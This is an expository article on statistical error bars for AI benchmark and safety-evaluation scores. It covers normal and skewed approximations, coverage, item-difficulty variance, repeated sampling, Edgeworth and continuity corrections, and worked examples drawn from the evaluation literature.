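# Normal and Gamma Confidence Intervals for Aggregate Benchmark Scores

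## What does the error bar on a benchmark score say?

A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, tasks or prompts) used to test an AI model, and the score is usually the share of items that the model passes. Many safety evaluations work similarly, with an evaluator sending the model a long list of prompts and counting the harmful outputs. Both numbers are sums over items of unequal difficulty. Both would also change a little if the evaluator ran the test again, and an error bar shows by how much.

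Most error bars on benchmark scores are calculated as if the total followed a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The actual distribution can be lopsided, especially when a model passes nearly everything or almost never does harm. One skewed curve for such cases is the gamma distribution, which has a fixed starting point and a long right tail. Whether a skewed curve would improve the error bar depends on what the bar is supposed to mean.

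### One score and its interval

Suppose a model attempts 500 items once each and passes 485. The score, p̂, is 485/500 = 0.97. The standard error estimates how far a score typically strays from its true value. For independent pass/fail items it is

√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.97 × 0.03/500) = 0.0076,

or 0.76 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 97% ± 1.5 points, or 95.5% to 98.5%. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 2.5% of its area beyond 1.96 standard deviations on each side. Statisticians call this the Wald interval.

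The same arithmetic works on the failure count, which is the number of items failed or harmful outputs seen. Here the count is 15, with an interval from about 7.5 to 22.5, or a failure rate between 1.5% and 4.5%. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the accuracy interval. Lopsidedness is easier to see in the rarer outcome, which in this example is failure.

The "true value" is the model's expected score, either on these 500 items (benchmark accuracy) or on the wider population of items they represent (generalized accuracy).

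### Coverage and tail error

The 95% describes the procedure for computing intervals. The particular interval from 95.5% to 98.5% either contains the true value or doesn't. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times and computed a new interval each time, the share of those intervals that contained the true value would be the coverage. A good 95% interval has coverage close to 95% whatever the true value is.

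The true value can lie above the upper end of an interval or below the lower end, and coverage counts both as misses. The chance of each is the tail error at that end. For a 95% interval based on the normal curve, each tail error should be 2.5%. But an interval that misses 1% of the time on one side and 4% on the other also has 95% coverage, so checking total coverage would not reveal the imbalance.

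Many people care about only one end of the interval. If the 15 failures are harmful outputs, a developer who has to show that the harm rate is below 5% needs only the upper end, 4.5%. An auditor who wants to prove that a safeguard fails more often than the 1% its vendor advertises needs only the lower end, 1.5%. Correct total coverage does little to reassure either of them, because it can hide an error at the end they rely on if an opposite error at the other end offsets it.

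### What the central limit theorem guarantees

The central limit theorem justifies using the normal curve. For independent item scores with the same distribution and finite variance, the difference between the average score and its true value, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as the number of items n goes to infinity. A version for pass/fail items of unequal difficulty requires only that the variance of the total grow without bound. Replacing the unknown true standard error with an estimate doesn't change the result in the same limit.

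The theorem describes only the limit, so it gives no sample size at which the tails become accurate. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error for finite n, but too loosely to help with a tail that holds only 2.5% of the probability. For 500 items that each have a 3% chance of failing, with a constant of 0.4748, it guarantees only that the normal curve's cumulative probabilities are off by at most about 12 percentage points. The actual error is much smaller.

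*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates the exact coverage of the Wald interval for many sample sizes and probabilities. For any fixed probability, the coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows, but erratically. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 items and then drops to 79.2% at 592.

The drop comes from evaluations with exactly one failure, whose intervals extend up to 2.958 failures. The true expected number of failures is 2.955 at 591 items, just inside the interval, and 2.960 at 592 items, just outside it. About 15% of evaluations have exactly one failure, and at 592 items their intervals no longer contain the true expected number.

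Textbook rules of thumb don't make the interval reliable either. A common one requires at least 5 or 10 expected passes and as many expected failures. Forty items with a 50% pass rate satisfy it, with 20 of each, but Brown and colleagues still found coverage of 91.9%. For any fixed number of items, coverage falls to zero as the true pass rate approaches 0% or 100%, because the model will most likely fail or pass every item. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Other intervals, such as Wilson's, avoid this problem.

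In language-model evaluation, the best-known warning comes from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated pass/fail results and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval had coverage of 92.5%. They consider the normal method fine for benchmarks with thousands of items, which is reasonable for middling accuracies but too generous when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found coverage of only 89.8% with 1,876 items. Only about nine failures are expected in that case, and the expected number of failures indicates poor coverage better than the number of items does.

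### Measuring lopsidedness

Cumulants are the standard way to describe how a distribution departs from the normal curve. The cumulants of a variable X are the coefficients κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … in the expansion of log E[e^(tX)] as κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + …, where E denotes the expected value. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is the average cubed deviation from the mean. When independent variables are added, their expectations E[e^(tX)] multiply and the logarithms add, so each cumulant of the sum is the sum of the variables' cumulants.

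Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when the right tail is longer. Every cumulant of a normal distribution after the second is zero, so a normal approximation keeps only the mean and variance of the total.

A total score has a Poisson-binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials with unequal probabilities. (With equal probabilities it reduces to the familiar binomial.) Each item has its own pass probability, the chance that the model passes it on one attempt. Take three items with pass probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and count failures, so that the chances of failing are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5:

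- no failures: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36
- one failure: 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.49, adding up the three ways it can happen
- two failures: 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14
- three failures: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

An item that fails with probability q has mean q, variance q(1 − q) and third cumulant q(1 − q)(1 − 2q). The cumulants of the total need only addition:

| Item | Mean (q) | Variance | Third cumulant |
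|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Fairly easy | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.096 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.168 |

The skewness is 0.168/0.50^1.5, or about 0.48. The coin-flip item adds the most variance but nothing to the third cumulant. The model rarely fails the two easier items, so they lengthen the right tail. An item that the model usually fails would lengthen the left tail.

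If a benchmark has n similar items, the variance and third cumulant of the total score both grow in proportion to n, so its skewness shrinks like 1/√n. The total therefore looks more normal as n grows, but this can happen slowly. For 500 items that each fail 3% of the time, the skewness of the failure count is 0.94/√14.55, or about 0.25, which is still half that of the three-item toy example.

### How evaluators report uncertainty

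The Wald formula is old, but the usual reference for it in language-model evaluation is Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the items as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible items. Miller recommends computing the standard error from the central limit theorem and printing it in parentheses under the score, along with the number of items. Readers can then calculate the 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller considers the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores, unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

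*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers often can't tell whether a reported difference is noise, though *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that their absence doesn't make every difference noise. The review doesn't cover papers published after 2024, or benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

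The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute now ask for confidence intervals in proposed guidelines, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). The coding benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses Miller's formula for its headline interval, computed over 100 tasks.

When charts include error bars, the bars often extend only one standard error on each side. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the bars in its main benchmark plots as "a confidence interval of plus and minus one standard error". For the 500-item case, such a bar runs from 96.2% to 97.8% and has about 68% coverage under the normal curve.

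In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo argues that people treat these bars as near certainty, and that many developers don't label them clearly enough to prevent the mistake. The only exception Arawjo found was the evaluation organization METR, which clearly labels its 95% intervals. The confusion matters most when comparing models. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, a gap at least that large would occur about 16% of the time between equally good models.

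### Wrong width, wrong shape, wrong target

An error bar can be too short or too long overall. The simplest case is reading one standard error as a 95% interval, and another is treating related items as independent. A subtler case occurs in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which has a second interval for variation between runs. The benchmark's developers score five runs separately and multiply the standard error of the five scores by 1.96. This makes the bar too short even if the scores are normally distributed, because five values give only a rough estimate of spread. The correct multiplier for normal scores is 2.78, from Student's t distribution. With 1.96, coverage is about 88% instead of 95%.

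An error bar has the wrong shape when it extends too far on one side of the score and not far enough on the other. Skewness causes this fault, which is the one a gamma distribution might correct. In an extreme case, with 500 items and one to three failures, the upper end of the Wald interval lies above 100%, and widening the symmetric bar pushes it further out of range. The checklist for authors at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), warns against symmetric bars that go out of range. It also advises authors who haven't verified normality to report a "2-sigma" bar, two standard errors each way, rather than call it a 96% interval. This is sensible because the bar's coverage, unlike its length, depends on the shape of the distribution.

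An error bar can be accurate for a different quantity from the one the reader has in mind. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* therefore reports separate intervals for the choice of tasks and for the variation between runs on the same tasks. Miller's interval is for the super-population and assumes that the items resemble a random draw from it. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Their example is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on those questions is weak evidence about problems with awkward numbers. Computing the interval from a different distribution would not fix that.

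## Does variation in item difficulty make the error bar too narrow?

Variation in item difficulty does not by itself make the error bar too narrow. The usual error bar uses one average pass probability, as if every item were equally hard. For a fixed list of items, unequal difficulty makes the total vary less than this assumes. For items drawn at random and answered once each, it makes no difference. Other mistakes do make error bars too narrow, such as counting ten answers to one question as ten questions, or treating related items as independent.

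### The same items every time

For benchmark accuracy, repeating the test would leave the items the same and change only the model's answers. An item with pass probability pᵢ adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the total, provided the answers are independent. Writing p̄ for the average pass probability, the sum is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

*The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives the variance in this form. The first term on the right is the binomial variance, which the usual standard error estimates. The second term, n times the variance of the pass probabilities, is subtracted, so it can only reduce the total. In the earlier three-item example, the binomial variance at the average failure rate is 0.587, and subtracting 0.087 for the spread between items leaves the total of 0.50.

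The reduction can be large. Here are three benchmarks with 500 items and 15 expected failures:

| How the items fail | Variance of the failure count | True standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Every item fails 3% of the time | 14.55 | 0.76 points |
| 30 items fail half the time, the rest never | 7.5 | 0.55 points |
| 15 items always fail, the rest never | 0 | 0 |

The Wald formula gives about 0.76 points in all three cases. On the last benchmark, the model scores exactly 97% every time, but its error bar extends 1.5 points each way.

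The tails shrink along with the variance. Tang and Tang describe a 1956 theorem by Wassily Hoeffding, which shows that for any cutoff at least one above or below the mean, the chance of a count at or beyond it is never larger than for a binomial with the same mean.

Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve, keeps at least 95% coverage however much the items differ in difficulty. The one-sided version can fall slightly short. In the worst case, one item fails about 5.1% of the time and the others never fail. A nominal 95% lower bound on the average failure rate is then too high whenever that item fails, so its coverage is about 94.9%.

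At 95% confidence, the repair changes only the lower bound for a count of exactly one, from about 0.0513/n to 0.05/n. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives a formula that works at every confidence level.

### New items every time

Generalized accuracy is accuracy on the wider population of items, so repeating the evaluation means drawing new ones. For questions about only the benchmark's own items, *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) requires coverage to hold for those items' particular pass probabilities. Coverage for generalized accuracy also averages over which items the evaluator draws.

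Suppose the evaluator draws n items independently from the population, and the model answers each one once. Let P be the pass probability of a drawn item, and let μ be the population average of P. Before an item is drawn, the model's chance of passing it is E[P] = μ. That chance fully determines the distribution of a pass/fail result, so variation in difficulty around the same average doesn't change it. The results for different items are also independent, so the number of passes is exactly binomial, with n trials and success probability μ.

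This holds for any number of items and any mixture of difficulties. For example, a random sample of 500 items gives the same distribution of failure counts, with the same variance, skewness and tails, whether every item in the population fails 3% of the time or 3% of items always fail and the rest never do.

So the usual standard error estimates the right quantity even when items vary in difficulty. The interval can still have poor coverage when failures are rare, but unequal difficulty isn't the cause. Brown and colleagues showed this problem with exact binomial calculations, which apply here unchanged.

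The two targets differ by a single term. The variance of one answer to a randomly drawn item splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P).

The within-item part of the variance comes from the model answering the same item differently on different attempts. The between-item part comes from which items the evaluator drew. If the items are fixed, only the within-item part remains.

One answer per item can't separate these parts. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit for an evaluator who plans several runs per task but looks at only one. If all the runs of each task agree, one run per task gives the exact score. But the same observations could come from tasks whose runs disagree, so an interval with guaranteed coverage has to stay wide.

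Their remedy is to repeat some tasks. With 880 coding tasks and a budget of 1,100 runs, the evaluator can run every task once and a random 220 of them twice, then count how often the two runs of a task disagree. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction was 30.6%.

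### Several answers per item

If the model answers each of n items K times, the average score has variance

(Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/K)/n

for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the Var(P) term drops out. More answers reduce the within-item part, but only more items reduce the between-item part.

Miller considers pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is 1/12, and the within-item variance is E[P] − E[P²] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. They sum to 1/4, the variance of a coin flip, matching the binomial result. Using K answers per item multiplies the variance for generalized accuracy by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two answers reduce it by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

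An evaluator might instead pool all nK answers and apply the Wald formula as if each came from a separate item. Miller warns against this. For 500 items in the evenly spread case, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy | Pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

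When models answer each question several times, the pooled formula gives an interval that is too narrow for scores on new questions and too wide for scores on the fixed set. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with 16 models and five runs per problem. The pooled interval was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for the fixed set.

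The errors were this large because the models were so consistent. On average, they had five passes or five failures on about 80% of problems. For the median model, between-item variance made up 74% of the variance of a single answer, so unlimited repetition would narrow its interval for new problems by only about 14%. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3 (temperature controls the randomness of answers), and Zhou and colleagues caution that a higher temperature could make repetition more useful.

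*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) still recommends the pooled formula for evaluating AI agents, although it also gives the correct decomposition later. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, the between-item share ranged from 30% to 77%. With 64 runs per question, the number used for most of the agents, those shares would make the pooled standard error 4.5 to 7 times too small for new questions.

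Two answers per item are enough to estimate the correct standard errors. Two independent answers to an item with pass probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of items whose answers disagree estimates the within-item variance. Suppose a model answers 500 items twice, fails 3% of the 1,000 attempts, and gives one pass and one failure on 20 items. The within-item variance is then about 0.02 of a total variance of 0.0291. The standard error is 0.45 points for benchmark accuracy and 0.62 points for generalized accuracy, compared with 0.54 points from the pooled formula.

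Greedy decoding, which takes the model's single most likely answer, isn't a substitute for averaging. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) compared one greedy answer with 50 sampled answers per prompt, using four open-weight models and four benchmarks. Averaging the samples reduced the standard error from 1.82 to 0.91 points for Ministral 8B on the reasoning benchmark MuSR, but only from 0.44 to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro. These figures imply that the between-item share of the variance was about a quarter in the first case and more than four fifths in the second.

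Greedy decoding can also change the score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR with greedy answers and 29.0% with sampled ones. Miller shows that greedy decoding can also make the error bar worse. If pass probabilities on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, greedy decoding makes every question a certain pass or failure. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is no smaller than with one sampled answer.

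### When the shape of the difficulty distribution matters

With one answer per item, the skewness of the total depends only on the average failure rate. With several answers, the mix of difficulties starts to matter. Let Q be an item's chance of failing. The third cumulant of the item's average over K answers is

E[Q(1 − Q)(1 − 2Q)]/K² + 3 Cov(Q, Q(1 − Q))/K + κ₃(Q),

where Cov is the covariance and κ₃(Q) is the third cumulant of the difficulty distribution. The first term comes from the randomness of the answers. The middle term is positive when items with higher failure rates also have more variable answers. As K grows, both fade and only κ₃(Q) remains.

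In Miller's evenly spread case all three terms are zero, because the distribution is symmetric. Safety evaluations with rare failures are rarely like that. The table gives the skewness of the average failure rate over 500 randomly drawn items, for three populations that all have a 3% failure rate:

| Population of items | 1 answer | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item fails 3% of the time | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
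| 6% of items fail half the time, the rest never | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 3% of items always fail, the rest never | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a few prompts cause nearly all the failures, running every prompt ten times barely makes the score's distribution more symmetric, because the skew comes from variation in how many of those prompts end up in the sample.

### Measuring both targets on real benchmarks

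NIST adopted the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (report AI 800-3, February 2026). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analyze 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions).

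They compare three kinds of intervals. The simple method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The "regression-free" method uses repeated answers and a separate variance formula for each target. The third method fits a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates the abilities of the AI models together with the difficulties of the questions, which it treats as random draws. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, the comparison on GPQA-Diamond came out as follows:

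| Interval | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, under extra assumptions |

The simple interval wasn't too narrow for either target. The mixed model's extra precision depends on how well its assumptions describe the questions, so evaluators should check the fit before relying on its narrower interval.

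Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show that the average score isn't enough to calculate both error bars. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. With equal numbers of questions and answers, the table task would therefore have the narrower error bar for benchmark accuracy.

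Difficulty labels from question writers don't solve this problem. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that they were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Evaluators need repeated answers to the same question to find out how consistent a model is.

The appropriate target depends on the claim. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends ignoring the choice of questions only when those specific questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Most benchmark scores are used as evidence of a broader ability, so they need the interval for generalized accuracy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also reports its run-to-run interval, which covers only benchmark accuracy, so that readers can compare it with the intervals for two other coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

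Evaluators who want the run-to-run interval should calculate it from item-level results. Wang gives an example with 100 coin-flip items and five runs, in which an evaluator can estimate the variance from the five overall scores or by averaging each item's variance across runs. The first estimate has about 500 times the variance of the second. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also has 100 tasks and five runs, but it uses the overall scores.

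### Comparing two models

Wang calls the within-item part "prediction noise" and the between-item part "data noise". Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models, and prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The ratio was about a sixth for two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

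This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that differences between problems dominated, because they measured the variance of a single model's score, while Wang measured the variance of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and much of the effect cancels out in the difference, leaving the randomness in the models' separate answers. Miller shows that comparing the models question by question reduces the variance of the difference by 2 Cov(P_A, P_B)/n, where P_A and P_B are the two models' pass probabilities on the same item.

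Miller's numerical example understates the benefit of pairing. It assumes two models with evenly spread pass probabilities, a correlation of 0.5 and no within-item variance. Miller says that pairing reduces the variance per question from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12, so pairing removes half of the variance instead of a third. The correction lowers Miller's estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference with 80% probability from 969 to about 727.

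Pairing and averaging work best together, because pairing cancels shared difficulty and averaging reduces the randomness of answers. Wang estimates their effect on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, for two models that each solve about half of them. Without either technique, the models' scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either technique alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

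The balance between the two kinds of noise also depends on temperature. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, Wang found that data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. To explain the stable total, Wang proposes that pass probabilities roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's overall accuracy. Under this distribution, many items have pass probabilities near 0 or 1, and half the variance of a single answer is between items and half is within them. The usual standard error would then be 41% too large for benchmark accuracy, even with one answer per item.

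If two models have the same pass probability on every item, the between-item variance cancels out of the difference between their scores. Each model contributes p(1 − p)/2 of within-item variance, for a total of p(1 − p). With one answer per item, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of either score alone, whereas the formula for independent scores makes it 41% larger. Wang recommends using the standard error of one score for the difference as a rule of thumb when models have similar accuracy. The rule can be wrong for particular pairs, because separate error bars on a leaderboard don't show how often two models fail the same items.

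## How does skewness change the tails of a total score?

Skewness makes one tail of a total score heavier than the normal curve predicts and the other tail lighter. If 500 items each fail 3% of the time, the expected number of failures is 15. The normal curve gives a 2.46% chance of 23 or more failures, and the same chance of 7 or fewer. The exact binomial chances are 3.06% and 1.68%. They add up to 4.74%, close to the normal curve's 4.93%, because most of the error cancels in the sum.

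The Edgeworth expansion adds correction terms to the normal curve, and the first term depends only on the skewness. With that term, the two chances become 3.14% and 1.78%. These figures apply to failure counts with a known mean and standard deviation. A confidence interval uses an estimated standard error, which rises and falls with the count, and this changes which end of the interval is too short.

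### Deriving the correction

The derivation adds up the cumulants of the items and then converts the result back into a probability. Let X be 1 if an item fails, which has probability q, and 0 if it passes. Its characteristic function is

E[e^(itX)] = 1 − q + q e^(it),

where i is the square root of −1. This is the same expectation that defines the cumulants, with i × t in place of t. Its logarithm has the cumulants as coefficients:

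q(it) + q(1 − q)(it)²/2 + q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)(it)³/6 + …

For independent items these logarithms add. The failure count therefore has mean m = Σqᵢ, variance σ² = Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ) and third cumulant

κ₃ = Σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(1 − 2qᵢ).

Now measure the count in standard deviations from its mean, as Z = (count − m)/σ. The linear term disappears, (it)² equals −t², and the logarithm becomes

−t²/2 + γ(it)³/6 + …,

where γ = κ₃/σ³ is the skewness. For n similar items, γ shrinks like 1/√n. The next terms, which involve γ² and the fourth cumulant, shrink like 1/n. Dropping them and exponentiating leaves

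e^(−t²/2) × (1 + γ(it)³/6).

*Edgeworth Expansions for Independent Bounded Integer Valued Random Variables* (Dolgopyat and Hafouta, 2020) justifies this form near t = 0 for variables with different distributions, as long as the variance of the total keeps growing.

The last step converts the characteristic function back into a distribution. The factor e^(−t²/2) belongs to the normal density φ(z), and multiplying it by (it)³ corresponds to taking minus the third derivative of φ. The corrected density is φ(z)[1 + γ(z³ − 3z)/6]. Integrating it gives the one-term Edgeworth expansion,

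P(Z ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) − γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/6,

where Φ(z) is the area under the normal curve up to z.

*The Chebyshev–Edgeworth Correction in the Central Limit Theorem for Integer-Valued Independent Summands* (Bobkov and Ulyanov, 2022) dates the start of the study of such expansions to Chebyshev's work in 1887. A misprint in the article's formula for pass/fail items gives the third cumulant the wrong sign.

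When the skewness γ is positive, the correction raises the probability of falling below the mean by about 0.066γ, so more than half the counts are below average. The correction is zero at one standard deviation from the mean. Farther out, it removes probability from the left tail and adds the same amount to the right tail. At z = 1.96, this amount is about 2.8γ percentage points, or about 0.7 points when γ is 0.25.

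Skewness can make a one-sided test reject too often or too rarely, while in a two-sided test the errors from the two tails are equal and opposite, so they cancel (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2022, *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion*).

### How skewed is a total score?

If n items all fail with probability q, the skewness of the failure count is

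γ = (1 − 2q)/√(nq(1 − q)).

When failures are rare, 1 − 2q and 1 − q are both close to 1, so the skewness is close to 1/√(nq), one over the square root of the expected number of failures. With 15 expected failures, this approximation gives 0.26 and the full formula gives 0.25. Adding items that the model almost never fails doesn't make the distribution of the number of failures more symmetric, because these items barely change the expected number.

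For 500 equally difficult items, the skewness of the number of failures is 0.63 at a failure rate of 0.5%, 0.25 at 3%, 0.12 at 10% and zero at 50%. The number of passes has the same skewness with the opposite sign. The pass count of a model that scores 97% therefore has a skewness of −0.25, and unusually bad runs are more likely than under a normal curve.

For a fixed list of unequal items, the average failure rate doesn't determine the skewness. These three 500-item benchmarks all have 15 expected failures:

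| How the items fail | Standard deviation of the count | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 items fail half the time, the rest never | 2.74 | 0 |
| Every item fails 3% of the time | 3.81 | 0.25 |
| 14 items always fail, 100 fail 1% of the time, the rest never | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the last benchmark, 14 of the failures are certain, so they add no variation. The number of remaining failures has a mean of 1, so its skewness is close to 1. The shortcut should therefore use only the expected number of failures on items whose outcomes are uncertain. The absolute skewness can't exceed 1/σ for any mixture of items, because each item's third cumulant is at most its variance in absolute value.

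### Why counts need a half-unit correction

A failure count takes only whole-number values, so its cumulative probability rises in steps, while the normal curve is smooth. Even a symmetric count doesn't match the normal curve unless the calculation allows for the steps.

*The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (Draper and Guo, 2021) illustrates this with Abraham de Moivre's normal approximation from the 1730s. In 100 trials with a 50% chance of success, the probability of 45 to 55 successes is 72.9%. The area under the normal curve from 45 to 55 is 68.3%. Extending the range by half a unit at each end, to 44.5 and 55.5, gives 72.9%. Augustus De Morgan first published this continuity correction in 1838.

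We can explain the half unit by adding random noise to the count, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The noisy total has a continuous distribution, and it is below 9.5 exactly when the original count is 9 or less. The area under a smooth curve up to 9.5 should therefore approximate the chance of at most 9 failures. The proof in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) uses this kind of smoothing.

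Classical theorems about the Edgeworth expansion often exclude counts because they assume Cramér's condition, which requires the absolute value of an item's characteristic function to stay below 1 by some margin for all large t. For a pass/fail item, the function 1 − q + q e^(it) returns to 1 at t = 2π, 4π and so on. The derivation above used only the function's behavior near t = 0. The peaks at the other multiples of 2π produce the steps, which are at least as large as the skewness correction.

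Fang and Liu (2022), in *Edgeworth Expansion by Stein's Method*, prove that for identically distributed whole-number variables the half-unit correction brings the error back to order 1/n. They note that any other offset would raise the error to order 1/√n, which is no better than omitting the skewness term.

Moving the cutoff by half a unit changes the probability by about φ(z)/(2σ). When failures are rare, the skewness is about 1/σ, so the skewness correction is about (z² − 1)φ(z)/(6σ). At the mean, the half-unit correction is three times as large as the skewness correction. Two standard deviations out, near the ends of a 95% range, the two are the same size, so correcting for skewness but not for the steps between possible scores would leave about half of the error.

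### An example with four expected failures

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 prompts, each with a 0.4% chance of producing a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is 4. How likely are 10 or more?

The Poisson distribution is a good approximation here. Tang and Tang explain in their survey that it works when the sum of the squared failure probabilities is small compared with the sum of the probabilities. Every cumulant of a Poisson distribution equals the mean, so the variance is 4, the standard deviation is 2, and the skewness is 4/2³ = 0.5.

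The exact Poisson probability of 10 or more is 0.0081. The normal approximation takes these steps:

1. The half-unit correction puts the cutoff at 9.5, which is z = (9.5 − 4)/2 = 2.75 standard deviations above the mean.
2. The area under the normal curve beyond 2.75 is 0.0030.
3. The normal density at 2.75 is 0.00909, so the skewness correction is 0.5 × (2.75² − 1) × 0.00909/6 = 0.0050.
4. The corrected probability is 0.0030 + 0.0050 = 0.0080.

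The normal curve gives the event less than half its actual probability. Without the half-unit continuity correction, the estimate would also depend on how the event is worded. "10 or more" gives 0.0013, while "more than 9" gives 0.0062, although they are the same event.

The agreement between 0.0080 and 0.0081 is partly luck. Adding all the next-order terms, including the one for the fourth cumulant, changes the estimate to 0.0086. More terms improve the expansion when the expected count is large enough, but an expected count of four failures doesn't guarantee an improvement at this cutoff.

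### Farther into the tails

The error of the normal curve depends strongly on how far out the cutoff is. For the same Poisson count with a mean of 4, the probabilities are:

| Failures | z | Exact | Normal | With skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1.75 | 5.11% | 4.01% | 5.49% |
| 10 or more | 2.75 | 0.81% | 0.30% | 0.80% |
| 12 or more | 3.75 | 0.092% | 0.009% | 0.047% |
| 14 or more | 4.75 | 0.0076% | 0.0001% | 0.0010% |

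The exact probability is 1.3 times the normal one in the first row and 75 times in the last. The expansion predicts this growth at first. Dividing the correction by the normal tail area gives a relative error of

γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6[1 − Φ(z)]),

and since φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)] is close to z for large z, the relative error grows roughly like γz³/6. Once this reaches 1, the correction is as large as the quantity it corrects, and the expansion is no longer reliable. In the last row even the corrected figure is more than seven times too small.

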